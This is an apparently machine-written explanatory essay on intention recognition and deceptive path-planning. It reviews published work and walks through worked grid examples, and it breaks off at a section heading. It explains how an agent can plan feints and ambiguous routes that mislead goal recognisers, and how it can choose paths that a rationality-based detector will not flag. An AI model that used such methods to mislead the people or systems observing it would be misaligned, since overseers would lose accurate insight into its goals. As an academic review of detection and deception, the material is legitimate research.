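# Recognising the intentions of a deceiver: why observers that expect honesty are misled, and what a better observer needs

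## What does an intention recogniser do, and what does it assume?

Intention recognition, or goal recognition, means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. An intention recogniser is a model that uses the agent's observed actions to assign probabilities to a list of possible goals. The observer is whoever runs the model and acts on its output. Airport security staff might use a recogniser to estimate which gate a traveller is walking towards, and a network administrator might use one to estimate what an intruder wants from a server.

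Most work on intention recognition concerns agents that are not trying to hide their intentions. A deceiver chooses its actions partly to give the observer a false or uncertain belief. If it knows roughly how a recogniser works, it can choose actions that lead the recogniser to a wrong answer. To see how, we need the recogniser's short calculation and the assumptions behind it, which designers often leave unstated.

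### Three relations between agent and observer

Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, credit Carberry (2001) with dividing intention recognition into three categories. In keyhole recognition, the agent behaves as it would if nobody were watching. In intended recognition, the agent wants the observer to understand and may go out of its way to be clear. In adversarial recognition, the agent hides its goal or suggests a different one.

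A man is walking down the middle of a wide corridor, with one door at the far left and another at the far right. If he is ignoring the observer, his path reveals little about his destination, because he has not yet had to choose a side. If he wants the observer to understand him, he would probably have moved towards his door by now, so his straight path is a bit odd. If he is hiding his destination, he would walk down the middle. What his path indicates therefore depends on his attitude to the observer, who usually cannot check it directly.

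Masters and Sardina (2019) point out in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that many current recognisers implicitly assume the keyhole case, along with rational and honest behaviour. The assumption of honesty is implicit because it follows from what the model leaves out, not from any line of the program.

### Planning run backwards

A planner is software that takes a starting situation, a set of actions with costs, and a goal, and searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An intention recogniser works in the opposite direction, inferring the goal from some or all of the actions. Older systems compared the observed actions with a library of plans, often written by hand. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner. For each candidate goal, its method computes the cost of the lowest-cost plan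 overall and of the lowest-cost plan that contains the observed actions in the observed order. It keeps the goal as a candidate only if the two costs are equal.

In one of their examples, an agent rearranges six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The lowest-cost plan for each word has a cost of 14. The agent takes T off A, takes R off E, and picks T up again. After those moves, only "tray" can still be spelled at a total cost of 14, so the recogniser returns "tray".

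This test is strict because it rejects goals outright instead of weighing them. An agent that wastes a single step may leave the optimal path to every goal, and the test then rejects them all. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaced this test with probabilities. Its example is a wandering walk across an 11-by-11 grid that fits no optimal path to any of six candidate goals. The newer model ranks the six goals, where the older test would have rejected them all. Three goals tie as most likely for the first three steps, two tie after the seventh, and the true goal is the single most likely after the eleventh.

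The ranking comes from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a goal given the observations is proportional to its prior probability (how likely it seemed beforehand) times its likelihood (how probable these observations would be if the agent had that goal). Priors come with the problem. The difficulty is the likelihood, and Ramírez and Geffner built it from costs. In the version that Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021), in *Extended Goal Recognition*, use, the whole recogniser fits on two lines:

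P(g | O) = α · P(g) · exp(−β · Δ(g, O))

Δ(g, O) = c(s, O, g) − c(s, g)

Here g is a candidate goal, O the observed actions and s the starting point. The term c(s, g) is the lowest cost of any plan from s to g, and c(s, O, g) is the lowest cost of any such plan that includes the observed actions. The cost difference Δ is the second minus the first, so it measures how much the observed actions add to the cost of reaching the goal. The constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the observed actions are no detour on the way to a goal, Δ is 0 and the goal keeps its full weight, but a long detour removes nearly all of it.

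This form follows from two premises, both of which Ramírez and Geffner state. The first is that an agent's probability of following a given plan for its goal falls exponentially as the plan's cost rises. The second, which they call an approximation, is that the single best plan for a goal can stand in for all the plans that reach it. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one contains the observed actions, counting plans would make the observations one third as likely as their absence, but the model treats the two as equally likely.

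The second term in their own cost difference was instead the lowest cost of any plan that *avoids* the observed actions. In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina proved that for movement on a map the simpler subtraction gives the same value unless every lowest-cost path contains the observations. The simpler subtraction also takes less than half the computing time.

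The parameter β sets how heavily extra cost counts against a goal. As β approaches zero, the probabilities flatten out and the observer learns almost nothing from behaviour. When β is above 1, even a small detour makes a goal much less probable. If the priors are equal, β affects how confidently the observer favours the top goal but not the order of the goals.

### Inverse planning in people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, reached the same idea from psychology. They describe understanding other people as applying the principle of rationality in reverse. We expect agents to pursue their goals efficiently, so we infer the goal from behaviour that looks efficient. In their model, the agent is more likely to choose an action the more efficiently it leads to the goal. The parameter β measures how deterministic the agent is, ranging from low values,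 where it often makes mistakes, to high values, where it almost always takes the best step.

They tested the model on people by showing sixteen participants dots moving through small mazes with three marked goals. They told participants that each dot was an alien heading for one of the goals. At set points the animation paused and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes the wall in the middle had a gap that offered a short cut to one goal. When a dot walked round the wall anyway, participants rated that goal less likely, since a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. When the wall was solid, participants rated two goals about equally likely after the same walk.

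The best version of the model correlated with the ratings at 0.97, but a crude rule that uses only the last movement reached 0.96. Stronger evidence for the model comes from trials in which the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. In those trials, participants rated one goal nearly twice as likely as the other based on the earlier path. The planning model predicted this, while the crude rule predicted that the two goals would be about equally likely.

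So people already expect efficient agency, at least in mazes, and software designers did not invent the assumption. But the cover story gave participants no reason to suspect that an alien was pretending, so the experiments show only how people interpret an agent's behaviour in the keyhole case.

Baker and colleagues open with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand. Their models represent these explanations as a noisy agent, an agent whose goal can switch and an agent with a subgoal, respectively. The goal-switching model fitted people's judgements best. They don't include the possibility that she turned to mislead somebody. An observer limited to these explanations who sees an agent head for one place and then swerve to another will conclude that it changed its mind.

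### The two-goal grid

For example, the formula can be applied to an agent that starts at (5,0) on a grid and moves horizontally or vertically, at a cost of 1 per step. Its candidate goals are A at (0,10) and B at (10,10). Each is ten steps up and five to the side, so the lowest cost of reaching either is 15. The observer sees every step, initially considers the goals equally likely, and uses β = 1.

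Suppose the agent walks straight up the middle column and then turns left.

| Position | Steps so far | Cost difference for A | Cost difference for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (5,10) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (4,10) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 |
| (3,10) | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.982 |
| (2,10) | 13 | 0 | 6 | 0.9975 |

At (2,10) the agent has taken 13 steps. Goal A is 2 steps away, for a total of 15, which is the minimum, so the cost difference for A is 0. Goal B is 8 steps away, for a total of 21, and its cost difference is 6. The weights are exp(0) = 1 for A and exp(−6), about 0.0025, for B. Scaled to add up to 1, they give A a probability of 0.9975.

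The probability of A varies with the observer's assumptions, but A remains more likely than B in each of the following cases. An observer who initially gave A a one-in-a-hundred chance would still end up at about 0.80. With equal priors, the probability of A falls to 0.95 when β is 0.5 and to 0.65 when β is 0.1. The original 2010 formula has a slightly different curve and would give 0.995.

The route to (2,10) makes no difference either. Masters and Sardina proved in their path-planning paper that the ranking of the goals depends only on the start, the goals and the agent's present position. Under the exponential formula the probabilities themselves are also unaffected: an agent that had wandered for 33 steps before reaching (2,10) would have cost differences of 20 and 26, and the gap of 6 would again yield 0.9975. The waste counts equally against both goals and cancels out. (The rationality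 measure, a score of how wasteful behaviour is for every candidate goal, is a later answer to this.)

### What the number rests on

Behind the 0.9975 stand three assumptions, and each has its own place in the formula.

The exponential term assumes that the agent is near-optimal under the same costs that the observer uses. This assumption can fail without any deceit. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Two routes to the store take equally long, and she always picks the one through the park to the north. One morning she walks east. A recogniser that assumes optimality rates the store and the workplace about equally, though anyone who knew her habits would say she was going to work. Elhadad and colleagues propose learning from recorded journeys how agents actually travel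 to each goal. They report that existing methods still often assume approximately optimal behaviour, so little has changed on this point since 2009.

The second assumption is that the agent does not choose its actions for their effect on the observer. It is harder to spot because it lies in what the formula leaves out. The cost difference counts steps, and no term represents what the observer will think. Suppose an agent bound for B takes six extra steps so that the observer will think it is bound for A. The model cannot represent that motive, so it treats the agent as one that wants B and has made a mistake, and it gives that explanation a probability of about one in four hundred.

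The tests that Ramírez and Geffner ran in 2010 show how easy this assumption is to miss. One of their domains was intrusion detection, in which a hacker may be trying to break into servers, vandalise them or steal information. With only 30 per cent of the hacker's actions visible and about 15 candidate goals, the true goal was always among those ranked most likely, and on average barely more than one goal held that rank. But the researchers had generated the hacker's actions by sampling from optimal plans, so the hacker never chose an action for its effect on an observer.

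Finally, the observer has to know all the candidate goals. The constant α spreads all of the probability over the listed goals, leaving none for any other place. If the agent at (2,10) has already reached its real goal, but that goal is not on the list, the recogniser still returns 0.9975 for A. Adding (2,10) to the list as a third goal changes the result to 0.499 each for A and the new goal. Learning from recorded journeys does not remove this assumption, since Elhadad and colleagues also use a finite set of goals fixed in advance. It does not remove the second assumption either, because the journeys in their experiments were optimal, noisy or habitual, and none was deceptive.

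### Showing the false and hiding the true

Whaley (1982) and Bell (2003) divide deception into simulation, which shows the false, and dissimulation, which hides the true. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) expresses both as statements about probabilities. In its example, a convoy carries a VIP to one of five destinations while an assassin's controller watches the road. Successful simulation makes the controller send the assassin to the wrong place, while successful dissimulation leaves her not knowing where to send him, though she may guess right.

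Both definitions need a distinction between the real goal, which the agent has, and a bogus goal, another candidate that it may pretend to have. Simulation occurs when some bogus goal is strictly likelier than the real one in the observer's eyes, and its size is the gap between the two probabilities. If the agent on the grid really wants B, then at (2,10) it is simulating, with a gap of 0.995. Dissimulation is a matter of ambiguity, of keeping several goals about equally likely, and Masters and Sardina measure it by entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the probabilities are equal. The same agent at (5,10) is dissimulating as well as anyone can with two goals. (Their formal definition of dissimulation is wider and takes in simulation as well. The narrower sense is the one that their measure captures.)

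The working definition of a deceptive step covers both. A step is truthful if the real goal is more likely than every other candidate goal. Otherwise, including when the real goal ties for most likely, the step is deceptive.

The definition of a deceptive step depends only on the observer's probabilities, so an agent can take one without intending to deceive. With equal priors, every path begins with a deceptive step, because no goal is more probable than the others at the start. An honest agent that wants B and walks straight up the middle column before turning right passes through eleven deceptive positions, from (5,0) to (5,10), even though no path to B is shorter.

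Masters and colleagues note that people build goal recognisers both to find out an agent's goal and to find out what an observer is likely to believe about it. An observer takes the 0.9975 as a fact about the agent, but a deceiver can use the same formula to predict the observer's mistake. Deceptive path-planning is the search for routes on which the formula predicts the mistake the deceiver wants.

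## How does a deceiver mislead a recogniser that expects honesty?

A deceiver chooses each step partly by calculating how probable the observer will find each goal afterwards. Masters and Sardina formalise this by extending the ordinary path-planning problem, which has a map, a start and a goal. They add the goals that the observer considers possible and a model of the observer, which is a rule that turns what the observer sees into probabilities for those goals.

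The cost-based formula does not depend on the route taken, so the deceiver can calculate the probabilities for every position before it sets out. Masters and Sardina call the result a heat-map. On the two-goal grid, a step up or down changes the cost of reaching A and the cost of reaching B by the same amount, so the probabilities depend only on the column. Goal A is likelier in columns 0 to 4, B is likelier in columns 6 to 10, and the two tie in column 5. If the agent wants B, every position in columns 0 to 5 is deceptive.

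### The last deceptive point

If the observer sees every step, the deception must end when the agent arrives, because the observer sees it stop at its goal. Every path therefore has a last deceptive point, which is the last step at which the observer does not rank the real goal as the single most likely. Masters and Sardina call a path strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive. On a weakly deceptive path, the observer ranks the real goal first for a while before that point, then stops doing so.

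A deceiver wants its last deceptive point to come late, but counting the steps before that point is a poor way to measure this. Masters and Sardina compare two paths to the same goal, one with its last deceptive point at step 312 and the other at step 203. The second is better because only 10 steps remain after that point, compared with 200 on the first. An agent could also delay the point indefinitely by walking in circles. Masters and Sardina therefore measure path completion, which is the lowest cost from the start to the goal minus the lowest cost from the agent's present position to the goal. Circling a bogus goal does not increase path completion.

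Here are four routes to B on the grid, with equal priors and β = 1.

| Route to B | Total cost | Last deceptive point | Path completion there | Steps left in plain sight | Highest probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right along the bottom row, then up | 15 | (5,0) | 0 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Up the middle column, then right | 15 | (5,10) | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Through (2,10), then right | 21 | (5,10) | 10 | 5 | 0.9975 |
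| Through A, then right | 25 | (5,10) | 10 | 5 | 0.99995 |

Walking up the middle column hides the goal for 10 of the 15 steps and adds no steps to the path. The feint through (2,10) adds six steps and gets the agent no closer to B before the deception ends, but it creates a stronger false belief. The observer is nearly certain that the goal is A, when she would otherwise be undecided.

Whether the detour is worth six extra steps depends on when the observer has to act. Suppose she can guard only one goal and must choose after ten steps. If the agent went up the middle column, it is at (5,10), and she guards the wrong goal half the time. If it turned left at once and then climbed column 2, it is at (2,7), and she guards A, the wrong goal. But if she can wait until step 17, the agent that turned left has reached (6,10), B is the likelier goal, and the detour has gained nothing.

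Masters and Sardina cite earlier experiments with both kinds of deception. Root and colleagues (2005) planned reconnaissance flights that took drones over every road that could carry military traffic, so the defender could not tell from the flights which road mattered. Shim and Arkin (2012) built robots modelled on squirrels that hoard food. When a robot believed that a competitor was watching, it also visited empty caches, and these robots kept their food significantly longer than honest ones.

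On the route through A, the agent has visited A and left it by the time it reaches (1,10), and most people would conclude that A was never its goal. The recogniser still gives A a probability of 0.9997, because going back would take only one step. Masters and Sardina expect a person to see through the trick once the agent fails to stop at the bogus goal, but they expect the automated observer to remain deceived for as long as the path lengths make that goal probable.

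### How close the agent can get

The three deceptive routes share a last deceptive point because no route can do better. Masters and Sardina derive the limit from three costs. Let a be the lowest cost from the start to the real goal, b the lowest cost from the start to a bogus goal, and c the lowest cost between the two goals. Now take a point on a cheapest route between the goals, at a cost of r from the real goal and therefore c − r from the bogus one. The observer is undecided at that point if the two cost differences are equal:

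r − a = (c − r) − b

r = (c + a − b) / 2

The real goal is more likely than the bogus one at any position closer to it than r. Suppose the agent is at a cost of d from the real goal. It must be at least c − d from the bogus goal, since otherwise the two goals would be less than c apart. The cost difference is then d − a for the real goal and at least c − d − b for the bogus one, and the first is smaller whenever d is less than r. Masters and Sardina call r the radius of maximum probability. If there are several bogus goals, the smallest r determines how close the deceiver can get before the real goal becomes the most likely, so the deceiver should pretend to want the bogus goal with the smallest r.

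For B on the grid, the radius is (10 + 15 − 15) / 2 = 5. Path completion at the last deceptive point therefore cannot exceed 15 − 5 = 10, and a path along the middle column reaches that limit. Of the positions five steps from B, only (5,10) is deceptive, so any path that reaches the limit must pass through it.

Masters and Sardina (2019) point out in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that the layout of the goals can make the radius very small or very large. If the real goal lies on an optimal path to the bogus one, the radius is 0. For example, with a third goal at (10,15), straight beyond B, the formula gives (5 + 15 − 20) / 2 = 0. An agent on an optimal path to B is then always on an optimal path to the new goal too, so the observer cannot tell which goal it is heading for until it stops. If the start lies on an optimal path between the goals, the radius equals a, and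 the agent reveals its goal as soon as it commits to a direction.

Unequal priors also move the boundary. If the observer starts 99 per cent sure of A, an agent walking along the top row remains deceptive as far as (7,10), three steps from B.

The 2019 paper suggests that observers can use the radius too. Airport staff who want to protect one gate could calculate it once and watch only the area inside it, where that gate is the most likely goal of anyone they see. Outside the radius, the gate may or may not be the most likely goal. At (10,0), for instance, the agent is ten steps from B, and the recogniser gives B a probability of 0.99995. The deceiver will have to cover the length of the radius undisguised.

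### What deception costs on larger maps

On the grid, the agent can reach the limit without lengthening its path. To measure how much extra distance this takes among obstacles, Masters and Sardina took 50 path-planning problems from two computer-game maps and added three candidate goals to each at random places. For each problem, they used A*, a standard search algorithm, to compute an honest shortest path, and they also computed four deceptive paths.

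The simplest deceptive strategy is to go to the bogus goal first and then to the real one. A second strategy takes a shortest path to the target point, which is the deceptive position at the edge of the radius, at (5,10) on the grid, and then continues to the real goal. A third modifies the second by inflating the estimated remaining cost wherever the agent is closer to the real goal than to the bogus one, which pushes the search towards the bogus goal. The last strategy removes every truthful position from the search before finding the lowest-cost path to the target point.

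Masters and Sardina cut each path off at the radius and ran the recogniser at six checkpoints along the rest. The table gives the percentage of paths that were deceptive at each checkpoint.

| Strategy | Mean cost | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest shortest path | 215.9 | 78 | 68 | 40 | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| Bogus goal first | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
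| Via the target point | 245.2 | 92 | 88 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 74 |
| Via the target point, leaning towards the bogus goal | 245.6 | 90 | 90 | 72 | 66 | 68 | 70 |
| Truthful positions removed | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A path that goes to the bogus goal first is 74 per cent longer than the honest path. The shortest fully deceptive path is only 15 per cent longer, and barely longer than the two paths that are deceptive only some of the time. Masters and Sardina conclude that a deceptive path need not ramble or loop. Finding the shortest one took nearly 7,000 times as much computing time as finding the honest path, mostly because the program worked out the probabilities at each position as it searched. Preparing a heat-map of these probabilities in advance would remove that delay.

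For the two intermediate strategies, the percentage of deceptive paths rises again just before the radius, so the observer must have identified the real goal on some of those paths and then lost it. Even among the honest paths, 40 per cent were still deceptive at the halfway checkpoint, although nobody had designed them to be. The perfect scores deserve less weight, at least for the last strategy, because its paths were built and tested with the same recogniser.

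Masters and Sardina assume that their observer is rational and naive, meaning that she does not expect deception. They consider both assumptions reasonable when she meets the deceiver for the first or only time.

### How much efficiency the observer expects

A feint works because the observer expects the agent not to waste steps. *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2022) makes that expectation an explicit part of the observer's model. Its parameter α measures how much inefficiency the observer allows for, so raising α has roughly the same effect as lowering β. In a world without chance events, the observer takes a path's probability to be proportional to exp(−cost/α). When α is near 0, she expects the agent to take only lowest-cost paths. As α grows without limit, she expects the agent to wander at random, and all goals remain equally likely to her whatever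 it does.

An observer of the last sort learns nothing, so no agent can mislead her about the goal, but she can't recognise an honest agent's goal either. Lowering β has much the same effect as raising α, though the match is not exact, because Savas and colleagues count all the paths to a goal and the cost-based formula keeps only the lowest-cost one. On the two-goal grid with β at 0.01, the six-step feint through (2,10) raises the probability of A only to 0.515, but an honest agent at (8,10), two steps from B, also raises the probability of B only to 0.515. Like β, α describes how careless the agent is, not whether it is deceptive.

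The agent in this model pays a penalty at each position on its way. To exaggerate, which is their word for simulation, it minimises the sum of

1 + P(real goal) − P(likeliest bogus goal)

The penalty is near 0 when the observer is confidently wrong, 1 when she is undecided between the real goal and a bogus one, and near 2 when she is confidently right. For ambiguity, the penalty is instead the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals. Savas and colleagues find the best policy by linear programming, which guarantees a global optimum. They then solve a second linear program to pick the quickest of the equally good policies, since an agent might otherwise linger wherever the penalty is 0.

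With probabilities from the cost-based recogniser at β = 1, the exaggeration penalties on the grid add up to 28.7 for an agent that goes right along the bottom row and then up, and 18.7 for one that takes the middle column. A lower total means a more deceptive path. A feint that turns left at once and climbs column 2 scores 10.3, by far the most deceptive of these three. A feint that climbs the middle column first and turns left only at the top scores 20.3, which is worse than taking the middle column without a feint. Both feints take 21 steps and have the same last deceptive point, so they score the same on path completion, which measures how far along the path the deception lasts. The penalty differs because it also reflects how wrong the observer is along the way.

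The deceiver exaggerates most towards an observer who expects moderate inefficiency. Savas and colleagues varied α, which sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be, on a small grid where each step costs 10. With α at 1 or below, the agent only had to avoid the area that an efficient agent would cross, because even a modest detour made the real goal look implausible. With α at 5, it had to go nearer the bogus goal to mislead the observer. With α at 20 or more, it took a shortest path, since no detour would have changed the observer's mind.

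The agent's deadline also affects whether it deceives. In a simulation on the streets of Manhattan with recorded traffic speeds, the agent had to arrive on time with a probability of at least 0.8. It drove more or less straight to its goal when given 30 minutes, but when given 40 it first drove as if heading for the bogus goal.

Savas and colleagues also tested their paths on people. In the first study, 320 participants each saw part of one path through a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles and two goals, and said which goal the agent wanted and how sure they were. The new method produced wrong guesses ten times as often as a shortest path, and twice as often as a method by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), which starts from the shortest path and improves it by small adjustments. Going to the bogus goal first worked well here too. Both it and the new method still fooled people halfway along the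 path, while the adjusted path revealed the real goal after a quarter of it.

The second study had 240 participants and four goals. This time the bogus-goal-first strategy failed because it visits the bogus goal nearest the real one, and that bogus goal was already on a shortest path. The new method significantly outperformed it on every measure. Compared with the adjusted path, the new method had no significant advantage in participants' first guesses, but it did when Savas and colleagues also counted second guesses.

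These studies are evidence that a path planned to mislead a mathematical model of an observer can also mislead people. They provide less evidence about Masters and Sardina's approach, because Savas and colleagues compared their own method with only the simplest of the four strategies and left out the lowest-cost fully deceptive path. The studies also assume that the agent knows α and how the observer measures path cost, and they do not show how much less deceptive the path becomes if the agent is wrong about these.

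### Observers who misremember

All of these observers notice and remember every step. Masters and colleagues wanted a model for deceiving human observers, who do neither reliably. Their extended goal recognition therefore tries to predict which goal a fallible observer will believe the deceiver has, whether or not that belief is reasonable.

Masters and colleagues begin with the priors. In Ramírez and Geffner's example of a wandering walk, the priors stayed equal throughout, and the true goal was rated most probable. Masters and colleagues repeated the walk but used the probabilities after each step as the priors for the next. In their version, one of the other goals is still rated more probable than the true goal after the agent has reached the true goal. The false belief therefore survives inside the radius, which should be impossible according to the earlier result.

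Turning each posterior into the next prior is ordinary Bayesian practice, but only if each update uses just the new observation. Here the likelihood covers the whole sequence of observations every time, as Ramírez and Geffner designed it to. The first step therefore counts in the first update, again in the second, and again in every update after that. Write Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on for a goal's cost difference after each step. The goal's weight after n steps, before scaling, is

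P(g) · exp(−β · Δₙ) with fixed priors, and

P(g) · exp(−β · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)) with reused posteriors.

If each update used only the change in the cost difference since the last step, the changes would add up to Δₙ, and the result would be the same as with fixed priors. The lingering belief in the wrong goal comes entirely from counting the same evidence repeatedly.

Reusing posteriors has a large effect on the grid. If the agent climbs the middle column, goes left to (2,10) and then walks right to B, an observer with fixed priors finds B the most probable goal from (6,10). With reused posteriors, A still has a probability of 0.9975 at (8,10), two steps from B, and stops being the most probable goal only at (9,10). If the agent feints early, turning left at once and climbing column 2, the observer remains almost certain of A even when the agent is standing on B, because it has counted the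 same three steps to the left again at each of the ten steps up.

Masters and colleagues mostly intend this as a model of human error, but they are not consistent. They write that earlier probabilities "ought properly" to become the next priors, which sounds like a correction to the older method and would be wrong as one. Elsewhere they call the repeated use of priors "a potentially erroneous but predictable aspect of human reasoning". They point to an experiment by Vered, Kaminka and Biham (2016), in which people committed to a goal too soon and held on to it after the probabilities should have shifted away from it. Counting evidence twice would produce that pattern, but other mistakes might too. Masters and colleagues support their model with worked examples and general findings from psychology, not with a test on people.

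They add confirmation bias by letting β change with each step. It equals 1 when the agent moves straight towards the goal that the observer already favours, and it falls when the agent does anything else. On the grid, a step away from the favoured goal reduces β to exp(−2), or about 0.14. An observer who favours A therefore gives full weight to each observation that follows a step towards A and about a seventh of that to one that follows a step away. With this bias, even the late feint leaves her more than 99.9 per cent sure of A when the agent reaches B. In an example by Masters and colleagues, an agent zigzags between two bogus goals before ending at its real one. On arrival, the standard recogniser ranks the real goal first, with a probability of 0.49. The extended one assigns 0.04 to the real goal and 0.96 to the bogus goal that the agent approached first.

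Their second addition is selective attention. When several things happen at once, the observer stores only one of them. Which one she stores depends on how conspicuous each event is and how well it combines with what she already remembers to form an efficient plan for some goal. A deceiver can therefore stage a second sequence of events alongside the real one, perhaps with a noisy confederate. If the staged sequence looks like an efficient journey to a bogus goal and the real journey looks roundabout, the observer stores the staged one, even when the two are equally conspicuous. Each staged event she stores makes the next one seem more relevant. Masters and colleagues compare this to a magic trick, in which the audience follows one story while the magician carries out another.

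Memory decay is the third. The observer forgets her earliest observations over time, and then calculates costs from the first position she still remembers. Suppose an agent bound for B walks right to (9,0) and then straight up. At (9,5), an observer who remembers the start gives B a probability of 0.9997. If she has forgotten everything before (9,0) and has no earlier belief to rely on, she considers A and B equally likely again, because walking straight up from (9,0) is not a detour on the way to either.

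So the radius limits a deceiver only against one particular recogniser. Against an observer with these weaknesses, the deceiver may be able to keep a false belief going all the way to the real goal. It is not yet known how far real people share the weaknesses in this form.

### Observers who can interfere

In more recent work, the observer can intervene. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) lets her place one obstacle on the map at some point during the agent's journey. She chooses the obstacle that she expects to add most to the agent's cost, given how likely she thinks each goal is. The agent now tries to give her beliefs that lead to a harmless choice, rather than beliefs that are as wrong as possible.

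Suttle and colleagues turned this into two objectives for the agent. One is to keep down the greatest cost the observer expects to be able to impose. The other is to keep down the actual cost of the obstacle her beliefs would lead her to choose. They compared both with the older methods of Savas and colleagues and with a cautious planner that always prepares for the worst obstacle. The older methods sometimes made high-cost detours to confuse the observer about goals that none of her obstacles could affect.

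Timing mattered a great deal, as it does for the guard on the two-goal grid. Each of the two test grids had a period when the observer's beliefs were sensitive to the agent's position and an obstacle could do serious damage. In one grid, this period ran from step 1 to step 5, and the new methods beat the older ones. In the other, it ran from step 19 to step 30. The new methods beat the older exaggeration method throughout, but the older ambiguity method overtook them after step 26. Outside these periods, the results were mixed.

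This observer can act on her beliefs, but Suttle and colleagues take those beliefs from the model of Savas and colleagues, so she still expects an approximately optimal path. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) models the adversary as a passive observer who also assumes that agents will follow an optimal path. Its planner works out only a few steps at a time, so that an agent or a team of agents can change goals or the degree of deception on the way. In both models, the observer gives no probability to the agent trying to mislead her.

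## Can a recogniser notice deception without modelling the deceiver?

An observer that doesn't expect deception can still notice wasted steps. If an agent heads for one goal, then turns round and heads for another, the observer can count the extra steps without knowing why the agent took them. The simplest defence against deception uses only this count. The more wasteful the agent's behaviour looks, the less confident the observer becomes in any goal.

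### Measuring waste when the goal is unknown

An action that is wasteful for one goal may be efficient for another. Masters and Sardina give the example of a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes wastes time if the cook wants eggs, but an observer who doesn't know the goal can't call it irrational. She can call the cook's behaviour irrational if the cook heats the oven, which none of the three dishes needs, or if the cook gets out a frying pan, then peels potatoes, then opens a can of soup.

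Their rationality measure follows the same idea:

RM = the maximum, over all candidate goals g, of c(s, g) / c(s, O, g)

For each goal, this measure divides the lowest cost of reaching it by the lowest cost of reaching it through the observed actions, then takes the highest of these ratios. The result equals 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one goal, and falls towards 0 as the behaviour becomes more wasteful for all of them.

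Masters and Sardina then replace the fixed β in the recogniser with one that depends on the measure:

β = RM^γ

P(g | O) = α · P(g) · exp(−β · Δ(g, O))

The positive constant γ sets how quickly confidence drops. An agent on an optimal path to some goal gets β = 1, as before. A wasteful agent gets a lower β, which flattens the probabilities.

With a fixed β, waste that counts equally against every goal cancels out. The original 2010 formula has a worse fault. Masters and Sardina proved that such waste raises the probability the formula assigns to the leading goal. On the two-goal grid, wandering for 33 steps before reaching (2,10) raises the probability of A from 0.995 to 0.9975. The new formula corrects this. After the same walk, the measure is 15/35, or 0.43, and the probability of A is 0.93 with γ = 1 and 0.75 with γ = 2.

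Masters and Sardina tested the formula on two paths across a small grid with three goals, using γ = 2. On one path, the agent sets off efficiently towards a goal and then keeps looping back to the same cell. The formula gives that goal a probability of 0.98 on the first visit to the cell, 0.58 on the second and 0.34 on the tenth, when the three goals are almost equally probable. On the other path, which zigzags, the 2010 formula with β = 1 gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and, about six steps later, gives a different goal more than 0.99. The new formula gives the same two goals 0.63 and 0.60.

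So the formula does what its designers wanted on erratic paths. They also suggest using low confidence to flag possible deception, and a very low rationality measure to flag an agent for closer surveillance in future. But nobody had chosen either path to deceive an observer.

### The measure on the feint

Here is the feint through (2,10), with equal priors and γ = 1. The agent wants B.

| Position | Steps so far | Rationality measure | Probability of B, β fixed at 1 | Probability of B, β adjusted |
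|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,10) | 13 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| (3,10) | 14 | 0.88 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| (4,10) | 15 | 0.79 | 0.119 | 0.171 |
| (5,10) | 16 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (6,10) | 17 | 0.71 | 0.881 | 0.807 |
| (7,10) | 18 | 0.71 | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| (8,10) | 19 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.986 |

At (2,10), where the observer is most wrong, the path is optimal for A, so the measure is 1 and gives no warning. It drops once the agent turns back, but it is below 1 while A is still the likelier goal at only two positions, (3,10) and (4,10), and there it barely raises the probability of B. From (6,10) onwards the observer correctly favours B, and the adjustment only makes her less sure. The measure then stays at 15/21, or 0.71, all the way to B, because the six wasted steps remain part of the path. Masters and Sardina leave to future work how to restore confidence when an agent seems to be back on track.

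With equal priors, changing β doesn't reorder the goals, so the last deceptive point is still (5,10). With unequal priors, lowering β can prolong the deception, because it gives the evidence less weight against the observer's initial belief. If she starts 99 per cent sure of A, the adjusted β keeps A ahead for one step longer than the fixed β does, as far as (8,10), where A has a probability of 0.58.

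An agent that walks up the middle column and then turns right hides its goal for ten steps, but the measure stays at 1 throughout because every step is optimal for B. A deceiver who knows about the measure can calculate it in advance and choose a path like this one. Someone who is merely lost and wanders for 33 steps before reaching (2,10) scores 0.43, while the agent that feints scores 0.71. An alarm set to go off below 0.5 would therefore flag the lost walker but not the agent that feints.

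### When deceivers do look odd

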